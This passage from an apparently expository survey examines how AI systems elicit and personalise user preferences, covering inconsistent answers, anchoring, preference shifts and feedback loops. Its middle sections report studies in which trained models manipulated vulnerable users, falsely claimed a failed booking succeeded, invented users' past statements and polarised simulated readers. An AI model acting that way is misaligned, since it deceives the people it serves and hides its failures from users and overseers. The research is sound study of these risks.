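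The researchers then trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73 percent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the single-session models learned from only about 60 answers each and had more random error than the models of different people, which used all their sessions. Even models trained on a perfectly consistent artificial rule agreed with each other only 89 percent of the time. The drop from 89 to 80 percent is better evidence that people's judgments vary from day to day.

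Later work studies how each person reaches such judgments. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits models to individuals' choices about who should receive a kidney and reports high accuracy compared with Bradley–Terry and standard machine-learning methods. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examines people's reasoning qualitatively, looking for nuances that such models leave out. A better model of how someone decides could help distinguish a real conflict between priorities from a mistake. But accurately predicting a person's answers from one period doesn't show that they would give the same answers a month later.

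The participants were not doctors or patients, and nothing depended on their answers. Someone asking an assistant about their own parent might answer more carefully, or waver more because the choice is painful.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

One explanation for these changes is that people had no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research supporting this view. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score on a numerical scale. If people were reporting an existing preference, both methods should rank A and B the same way. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment.

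An assistant could cause such a reversal by how it asks. A user might choose a brief reply over a thorough one because it is easier to read, but give the thorough one a higher score when rating each reply because it covers more. PReF collects choices and CAPE collects ratings, so the two systems could build different profiles of the same person even if both interpreted every answer correctly.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", answers people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant when they have no opinion. In PRISM, the collection of rated conversations used to test LoRe, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classify this as a non-attitude because a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They may be right, but PRISM participants rated up to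 four replies to the same message, so this person may have scored the reply higher when the others were worse.

A user's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In another dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

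The opposing view is that people have stable values where they have relevant experience. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They say people improvise mainly in unfamiliar situations, and that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply probably reflect real preferences. They list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes.

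By these standards, each view is partly right. Hill's users had seen the films they rated, and their ratings were fairly consistent after six weeks. Schwartz's values form much the same circle in dozens of cultural groups, which would be hard to explain if most people made up their answers. But people with stable general values may still give unstable answers about a particular conflict. Someone may have cared about both family and independence for decades without ever having to rank them. A new user who has never faced a choice like the job in the distant city may be trying to rank them for the first time when the assistant asks.

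### What people say and what they choose

Consistent answers can still be poor guides to what a person will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies. Before their conversations, participants had scored the importance of attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety from 0 to 100. Most attributes got high scores (helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89), so the researchers looked at which ones each person scored higher than the rest.

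Each attribute was first represented by a feature of the text that a program could measure. On average, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not raise their ratings significantly more for replies that scored higher on that measure. The strongest textual influence on ratings was length, which the survey had not asked about. Among replies to the same message, an increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher.

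Some of the measures were crude, so this doesn't show that people were wrong about themselves. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalized words, and it barely tracked which replies participants found factual. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who said they cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. A request like "I want factual answers" is therefore informative, but an assistant can't tell from it which words to write.

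People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later replies. Their general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it. A new user's reaction to an actual reply, such as "this is too long", may therefore be more useful than a score for how much they value conciseness.

Personal information hardly improved predictions of which replies people would prefer. The largest gain was 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone likes. Part of the reason is that the PRISM dataset has a median of only six conversations per person. *Drift* (2025) reports a similarly weak result. GPT-4 Turbo predicted PRISM users' choices with about 57 percent accuracy from their self-descriptions and stated preferences.

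Some of the gap between the preferences users state and the ones they act on comes from flattering self-description. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes, in a summary of earlier research, that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. For example, a user may ask for blunt criticism and then give low ratings to every reply that contains it.

A user's behavior doesn't always reveal their real preference either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who says they want to learn a subject but keeps asking for direct answers. On reflection, they may endorse the goal they stated.

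### Answers meant to steer the system

Users may also answer with the system's future behavior in mind. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models this as a repeated game between a user and a platform. A naive user reacts to each item based only on its value to them now, while a strategic user chooses reactions that maximize total value over all the rounds they expect to play. Suppose clicking "like" takes no effort and the user expects it to make each of the next 20 songs 0.1 points better. The click is then worth 2 points to them, even if they dislike the current song.

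Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They told half of the 657 people in their analysis that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player in fact chose all the songs in these sessions at random, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behavior.

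Participants who believed likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip more songs within the first five seconds.

The experiment shows that people change their behavior based on how they think an algorithm works, but it doesn't show that they misreport their tastes. Someone who clicks "like" more often may be giving an honest opinion in the form they think the algorithm uses. The survey afterwards gave clearer examples of misleading signals. One participant hated a particular Blink-182 song but clicked "like" on it to get more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want their recommendations to fill up with similar ones. About 47 percent of respondents described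 doing this kind of thing on real platforms, but ChatGPT classified the responses, and its totals varied considerably between runs.

An interview can create the same incentive. In the earlier example of shrinkage, a user who wanted 400 words got 300, because the assistant moved the estimate halfway toward the average of 200. A user who understood this could ask for 600 words and get 400. Users with ordinary tastes would have little reason to exaggerate. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which users emphasize how they differ from others, which particularly affects minorities.

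An assistant could reduce users' incentive to hide their preferences by letting them set a preference directly and limit it to one task. Someone who can ask for a brief reply "just this time" has less reason to hide that they liked it.

### Interviews that tolerate errors

The simplest protection is to model the user's errors, as in the 15 percent example. But a fixed error rate doesn't fit the kidney study, where people were almost perfectly consistent on clear cases and much less so on close ones. The Bradley–Terry formula fits better. It predicts that a person will choose the option they value more 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 more to them than the other, and 62 percent of the time if it is worth only 0.5 more.

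Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult choices reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but that people make these choices least consistently. This is a problem for systems that choose their own questions. Choosing by entropy alone makes it worse, because it favors questions on which people are torn and answer at random. Information gain discounts this randomness, but only if the model includes it.

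Repeating a question helps when the errors are random. In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues asked users to rate films a second time and used the new ratings to clean up the data, which made recommendations significantly more accurate. They also studied repeating only some ratings, since rating everything twice is impractical. In the 15 percent example, asking the same question again adds about 0.21 bits, roughly half as much as the first answer. With only five questions, asking a new one is often a better use of the user's time than repeating one. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking difficult questions with serious consequences more than once, at different times.

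Asking the same question again within a minute is less useful, because the user may just repeat the first answer to appear consistent. A reworded question or a concrete example is a better check. If the user says independence matters most but prefers advice that puts family first, the assistant can ask about the conflict.

A "no opinion" option prevents some made-up answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to surveys can change the distribution of responses dramatically. Some users will choose it to save effort, and the assistant then has to rely on its population prior, but that is better than treating a forced guess as a personal value. Asking how strong a preference is also helps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were less consistent when they had rated a reply only slightly better, so it tested its models on strong preferences alone. This made the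 test data more reliable but removed the harder cases.

Finally, an assistant can hold a guess without acting on it. Suppose a reply based on a correct profile is worth 1 point more to the user than a neutral reply, and one based on a wrong profile is worth c points less. If p is the chance that the profile is right, using it pays on average when

p > c / (1 + c)

For tone, a wrong guess might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so any confidence above 50 percent is enough. For advice about a frail parent, a wrong guess might do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which raises the threshold to 90 percent. One answer with a 15 percent error rate gives 85 percent confidence, which is enough to adjust the tone but not the advice. Until it has more evidence, the assistant could set out the considerations on both sides.

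This rule depends on a realistic estimate of the error rate. If 30 percent of answers are flips and the assistant assumes 15 percent, two matching answers make it 97 percent confident when it should be only 84 percent. It would then give the personalized advice even though the correct confidence is below the threshold. A developer could check the assumed rate by asking a sample of users the same questions again a few weeks later.

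## Can the process change what the user wants?

An answer can also mislead because of how the assistant asked for it. A sign-up screen that shows a guess about the user may pull the user's answer toward that guess. A system trained to win approval may learn to make people easier to please, and an assistant that knows someone's values can use them to flatter or persuade that person. Some of these effects change only what people report, while others, called preference shifts, change what they want.

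### A displayed guess pulls answers toward it

Many film sites show a predicted rating beside the stars where users enter their own. In a 2003 paper, *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. With no prediction on the screen, people mostly repeated their earlier scores. When the screen showed a "prediction" one point above or below the old score, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. Users could detect that a system was manipulating its predictions, but their ratings still moved.

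Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of a starting number on a person's later estimate. In the classic demonstration, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Their estimates leaned toward the number on the wheel.

Cosley's participants were remembering films, whereas *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, tested people forming an opinion for the first time. The work appeared in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom they had never seen. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of how they would rate it, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the average ratings they gave.

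| How the prediction appeared | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, stated plainly | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, stated plainly | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The difference of 0.70 equals 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. Showing the prediction before rather than after the episode made no significant difference, so it seems to influence people when they choose a rating, not while they watch. It probably changed their ratings more than their enjoyment of the show. But a recommender stores the rating and would treat it as the person's taste.

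The two groups did not differ significantly with the tentative wording. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring depends on how reliable the system seems. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, so the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 could be due to chance.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. When the displayed prediction was 1.5 points above the true one, participants' ratings were 0.40 points higher than the true prediction. When it was 1.5 points below, their ratings were 0.12 points lower. Showing the true prediction had no effect compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings moved 0.35 points for each point of distortion, and there was no sign that people ignored small distortions. The effect varied greatly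 between individuals, and some people did not follow the displayed number at all.

Anchoring also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Dev would give a film a 2 without seeing a prediction, but the site shows a predicted rating of 4. If Dev's rating moves 0.35 points toward the prediction for each point of difference, Dev enters 2.7. The measured error is then 1.3 points instead of 2, and the system learns from a rating that its own prediction has shifted.

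People who are spending money may be harder to sway. *Culling the Herd* reports a 24-week experiment on a video service, where 22,043 users rented films from a menu that displayed altered numbers of "likes". A higher number increased rentals regardless of the film's quality. But there was little evidence of herding, in which a false early lead keeps growing because people follow one another.

### Defaults, wording and order at sign-up

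An assistant could reproduce these experiments by accident. Its sign-up screen might preset a slider or include a note that most similar users prefer detailed answers. Pre-filling the answers saves effort, and a system like CAPE already has a predicted answer to every question before the user sees it.

Starting a slider at the average of earlier users' answers counts the population prior twice, because the default pulls the new user's answer toward the average and the assistant then pulls its estimate toward the average again. Suppose earlier users rated their preference for detail at 4 out of 5 on average, and a new user's preference is 2. If the assistant gives the user's answer the same weight as the average, an answer of 2 produces an estimate of 3. But a slider that starts at 4 might draw the answer up to 2.7, which would raise the estimate to 3.35. People with uncommon tastes are affected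 most, because the default is furthest from what they want.

The order of the questions may matter too. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) examined ratings in two real systems, one of them MovieLens, and found that users tend to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one. The effect fades with the logarithm of the number of ratings in between. Some of this pattern could arise because people rate similar films together, such as all the films in a series. Shuffling the questions for each user would keep such a bias from building up in the population data, but it would not correct any one person's profile.

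A safer design starts with a blank scale and reveals the system's guess only after the user answers. Adomavicius and colleagues used this order to collect clean ratings for their recommender. The tentative wording might also help, if its effect in the sitcom experiment was real.

These experiments were about television, films and jokes, which few people feel strongly about. Someone with firm religious views would probably change their mind less, and someone who has never had to decide whether family or independence matters more to them might change theirs more.

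### How a system gains by changing its users

Anchoring needs no incentive, only a careless screen. A system that learns from rewards can have a reason to change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers uₜ and the chosen item as another list xₜ. As in the factor model for films, the value of the item to the user is uₜ · xₜ. A recommender built for long-term engagement maximizes the expected total:

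E[u₁ · x₁ + u₂ · x₂ + … + u_T · x_T]

What the user sees at one step can affect their preferences at the next. The system can therefore raise the total either by finding better items or by changing u so that the items it already has score higher. The formula gives no reason to prefer the first method. A system that completely replaced a person's preferences would still count as successful if the person stayed engaged.

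Suppose a user likes to weigh options but approves of only half of an assistant's comparisons, because good ones are hard to write. If the assistant instead sent three replies that belittle deliberation, the user would approve of only 20 percent of them, but would then be content with quick recommendations and approve of 70 percent of those. Over ten replies, respecting the original preference gets 5 approvals on average, while changing it gets 0.6 + 4.9 = 5.5. Changing the preference gets more approvals on average in any conversation of eight or more replies. An assistant that considered only the next reply would never start belittling deliberation, because the user would be more likely to approve of a comparison.

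The incentive therefore comes from planning ahead, which reinforcement learning adds. But Carroll and colleagues point out that short-sighted systems can also shift people's preferences, even without an incentive to do so.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls deliberately changing what a user wants "user tampering" and analyzes it with a causal diagram. On the intended path, a recommendation leads to a click, which leads to a reward. On another path, the recommendation changes the user's hidden interests, which change later clicks and therefore later rewards. A designer cannot simply remove this path, because the system has to learn from clicks and clicks depend on interests.

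Tampering with a user's interests is possible, or "learnable", if the system can affect those interests and would gain by doing so. It occurs, or is "exploited", if in at least one situation the system chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests.

### Tampering in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small news recommender to see whether a standard learning algorithm would find this strategy. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to at most 75 percent. The researchers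 based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

With left-wing users, the algorithm used about the first quarter of the session to identify their political leaning. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. By the second half, the users had become more partisan, and it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't shift centrists' interests, because it couldn't do so in a way that increased clicks.

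Tampering earned about as many clicks as a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source. Repeated training runs still produced tampering. A company could therefore end up with a system that polarizes its users for almost no gain in clicks.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users who adapt their tastes to the content they expect to see. Users with some tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. The table compares a recommender that considers only the next choice with two that plan ahead. It scores users' choices by the preferences they had at the time, by their original preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

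| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender scored highest on engagement, the only measure an ordinary company would track, but its users ended up with items that were worth nothing to them by their original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

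A real company cannot observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from past choices. By these estimates, the planning recommender still ranked below the penalized one. But the model scored the planning recommender's choices at 1.28 by original preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, when the true figures were −0.08 and −1.09. A developer who relied on these estimates would have mistaken a harmful system for a mediocre one.

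Both teams made their simulated users easy to change, so the results show that a learner will find such a weakness, but not how easily real people can be changed. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. This is hard to measure because it requires knowing what the same people would have wanted under a different system. The temporary shifts in *Deflecting the Value Compass* are some evidence that chatbots can influence real people, but those chatbots had not learned to do this for a reward.

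### Training a language model on user approval

Developers can also train language models on user approval, such as a thumbs-up, which is free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some of that approval is misguided in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B talk to simulated users. After each round, they trained it toward the conversations users liked most and away from those users liked least.

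| Conversation | Why approval was a poor guide | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about temptations such as drugs or theft | The user rewarded encouragement | To encourage the behavior |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | The user could not see the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The harmful choice felt good at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
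| Political questions | The user rewarded agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, yet the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with a description of the user, which implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A reviewer could miss such narrow misbehavior, since there is a 13 percent chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations would include no vulnerable users.

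The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

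The simulated users were instructed what to reward, and Williams and colleagues argue only that they are realistic for some minorities of real users. Later evidence suggests the problem is broader. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with a model. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, so a system trained on their ratings would learn to flatter.

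In a similar case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much of the problem came from user feedback.

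### An interviewer that invents the user's past

Training can distort the questions as well as the answers. Besides CAPE, Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to interview simulated users. In one version, where a cooperative simulated user added a sentence or two to each reply, the interviewer began to make up statements and attribute them to the user.

One of these users was Piotr, a 39-year-old violin maker from Kraków who had a question about a child's psychiatric symptoms. He wanted the symptoms grouped into recognizable patterns, and he wanted to take in the explanation at his own pace. The interviewer began by falsely telling him that he had mentioned a preference about "social learning energy", and asked how much of it he wanted. All five questions relied on invented claims about him, including that he knew about the complications of blood transfusions.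 Piotr never objected. Four of his five answers contained no useful information, and the interviewer found neither of his real preferences.

Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model found a way to score well without doing the task. The example shows only that nothing in the training discouraged the inventions, not that they raised the score. A simulated user who corrected false claims might have stopped them early.

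Real people would sometimes object to a false reminder of their own words, but perhaps not reliably. Cosley's participants moved toward false predictions about films they had already rated, and a false reminder could have the same effect. It would be especially hard to challenge if the assistant has memory, because the user may assume they said it months ago. An assistant could guard against this by quoting the stored message whenever it refers to something the user said earlier.

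### Using a profile on the person it describes

A correct profile can also cause trouble. If a user puts tradition first, an assistant can reasonably consider this when giving advice about a wedding, but it should not let this affect its answer about whether a traditional remedy cures an infection.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Context about the user generally made the models more agreeable. Stored summaries of the user had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also repeated users' viewpoints more often, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately. Better elicitation could therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse. OpenAI reported that memory in its own product had worsened sycophancy in some cases,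 but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

An assistant could also use a profile to change someone's mind, though the evidence that personal data help with this is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it persuaded people more often than human debaters did. Without those details, it did not do significantly better than humans. The study compared GPT-4 with humans in both cases but did not directly compare the two cases with each other, so the results support personalization less than they seem to.

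*Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote tailored and untailored messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people. Training and prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness far more than personalization did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

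For politics, then, a persuasive model is a bigger concern than a personalized one. But these experiments mostly used demographic and political details in a single exchange, while an assistant may know a person's values, worries and habits from months of conversation. They also tested whether personal data help a model tailor its arguments, whereas the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment used personal information to choose its targets. Choosing targets requires much less skill, so a model that can't tailor an argument may still recognize who is likely to accept a bad one.

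### When does influence become manipulation?

All advice influences people, and much of it is meant to. If the person with the job offer in a distant city forgets to consider who would care for their parent, a good advisor brings it up, even though this may change the decision. People often can't tell from the words alone whether an influence is manipulative. In the booking experiment, one trained model asked the user whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A travel agent might sensibly ask the same thing, but here the question was manipulative because the model had failed to book the trip and was hiding that from the user.

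Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the user's preferences with a baseline that seems safe. Their measure adds up how much more the chosen items are worth under the new preferences than under the baseline ones:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

With natural preferences as the baseline, D is 8.58 for the planning recommender, 3.70 for the short-sighted one and 0.71 for the one with a penalty. A developer could investigate any system with a high score before releasing it. But the score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Using the person's original preferences would count all personal growth as damage. Random recommendations are a tolerable stand-in for having no recommender, but it would not make sense to represent having no assistant with random replies. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless systems.

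Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition suggests a test based on the system's incentives instead, which is whether the system would have acted differently if it could not affect what the user wants. This test doesn't require deciding which preferences are natural. It also catches the news recommender, which would then have had no reason to show left-wing users right-wing articles. But a good tutor who hopes that a student will come to enjoy proofs also fails the test, because the tutor would teach differently if the student's tastes could never change. The test also misses accidental changes to what the user wants, such as those caused by a default that nobody chose for its effect.

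Manipulation can be hard to detect by reading a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad, they found some apparent plans to manipulate users. More often, the models wrote elaborate justifications for whatever behavior the training had rewarded. Someone could read many of these justifications without finding a stated intention to deceive.

Philosophers often focus on whether the influence is hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The failed booking fits this definition well. Anchoring is harder to classify, because the user can see the number on the screen but probably not its effect on their answer. Disclosing that effect may not prevent it, since Cosley's participants could detect manipulated predictions and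 their ratings still shifted.

Another approach is to ask whether the person endorses the change, but it is hard to decide when to ask. Beforehand, people may reject changes they would later be glad of, such as learning to like difficult music. The influence may also have shaped any judgment they give afterwards, as with the people who trusted the flattering model more. Approval at both times would be fairly strong evidence that a change was acceptable, but few people can say in advance how they would like their values to develop.

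A developer could test whether personalization changes users' values. It could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant with or without personalization, then ask both groups the same questions about their values before they start and again six months later. If the groups' answers diverged, personalization would be the likely cause. Someone would still have to judge whether the change was good, because users might rank family higher than before either after learning more about a parent's illness or after their assistant repeatedly made them feel guilty.

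## Do the first answers lock the user in?

An early guess about a user can persist even if the system never changes what the user wants. If an assistant guesses that a new user likes brief replies, it will mostly send brief replies. The user approves of some of them, which the assistant records as more evidence for brevity, and it seldom sends the thorough reply that the user might have liked just as much. This is a feedback loop, because the system's output shapes the data it learns from next. When the early guess persists as a result, it is called entrenchment.

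### An example with exact numbers

Suppose an assistant counts the successes of brief replies and of thorough ones, with both counts starting at 1. One sign-up answer adds 1 to the brief count, which makes the counts 2 and 1. The assistant then chooses each style with a probability equal to its share of the total count, and adds 1 to the chosen style's count whenever the user approves. This user likes both styles equally and approves of every reply.

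The next reply is brief with probability 2/3, which raises the brief share to 3/4. Otherwise it is thorough, and the brief share falls to 2/4. The expected share is

(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(2/4) = 2/3

The same thing happens at every later step, so after one answer, the expected share of brief replies stays at two-thirds. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same color.

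Two-thirds is an average over many such users. Each user's share of brief replies eventually settles at some value, and the chance that this value is below x is x². So 75 percent of these users end up with mostly brief replies. For 19 percent, more than nine in ten replies are brief, and for 1 percent, more than nine in ten are thorough. The share settles because each new success changes it less as the record grows. The first thorough reply can lower the brief share by 17 percentage points, but after 300 successes, another thorough reply lowers it by about 0.2 points.

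A user who likes both styles equally loses little by being locked into one. Another user might approve of 60 percent of thorough replies and 50 percent of brief ones, but ask for brevity at sign-up because they were in a hurry. Thorough replies would eventually become more common, but even if every step went exactly as expected, the counts for the two styles would not be equal until after about 229 replies.

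Random trials weaken the effect of the first answer. The table shows the average share of successful answers that are brief when the assistant picks a style by coin toss in a fixed share of rounds. The user is again the one who likes both styles equally.

| Replies chosen by coin toss | After 10 approvals | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 65% | 62% | 59% |
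| 30% | 61% | 56% | 53% |

With any fixed share of random trials, the average eventually reaches 50 percent. But when that share is 10 percent, removing half of the original bias takes about 3,500 approvals, because the trial results join a growing record of replies that the first answer helped to choose.

### What happens when a recommender trains on its own results

Recommender systems have a similar loop, though they retrain on far more data than one user's approvals. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. Users know most of what an item is worth to them, but they are more likely to pick items near the top of the recommender's list. Ten new items arrive at every step.

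The researchers compared users' choices with the ones they would have made under ideal recommendations. They paired each user with the most similar other user and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people each choose ten films and have four in common, the index is 4/16, or 25 percent.

When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When it retrained at every step, all the methods except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, and the effect kept growing without improving those choices. Recommending popular items had the strongest effect across the whole population. The users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbors', which suggests that people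 with uncommon tastes are harmed most.

Other models let tastes move. In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a click raises a user's interest in an item and ignoring the item lowers it. The paper calls an interest degenerate if it can drift without limit from where it began. In the simplest version, each showing changes the interest according to

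new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

Interest moves exponentially away from its balance point if k is positive and settles there if k is between −2 and 0. With b at zero and a starting interest of 1, twenty showings raise the interest to 6.7 when k is 0.1 and reduce it to 0.12 when k is −0.1, as with someone who tires of a subject. The more general condition for interest to degenerate is also easy to meet. It holds if the system keeps showing the item forever and there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling.

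The recommender then mainly affects how fast this happens. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, systems with perfect information about the user's interests caused the fastest drift. Thompson sampling was slower, an upper-confidence-bound method slower still, and random recommendation slowest. Every method except random soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. Adding a little noise to a system with perfect information sped up the drift, because the noise helped it find those items.

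Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, while collaborative filtering depends on the relations between them. They use latent factors instead, and assume that people like what suits them slightly more than the system predicts and dislike the rest slightly more. The system adjusts its estimates to match, the user again goes slightly beyond them, and the cycle repeats. They prove that the user's vector of factors grows at every step and that the only point of balance, a user with no preferences, is unstable.

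The paper's conclusion is close to its assumption. In most of the simulations, the system predicts a 62 percent chance that a user will like an item when the true chance is 79 percent, and this gap never closes however often the system corrects itself. The proof does not apply to users whose tastes the system can eventually match.

Rashid and colleagues foresaw two forms of the problem in 2002, when they compared ways of choosing films for new users to rate. Asking about popular films could produce a "winner takes all" system that recommends only films with general appeal. Asking each person about films similar to those they had already rated could split users into small groups with little in common. An assistant could similarly treat everyone as the average user, or fit itself more and more closely to each person's first answers.

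### Filter bubbles on real platforms

The evidence that recommenders create filter bubbles, in which a person is shown a narrow selection of content, is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did.

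Later experiments changed the feeds of real users. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users and found no measurable effect on polarization.

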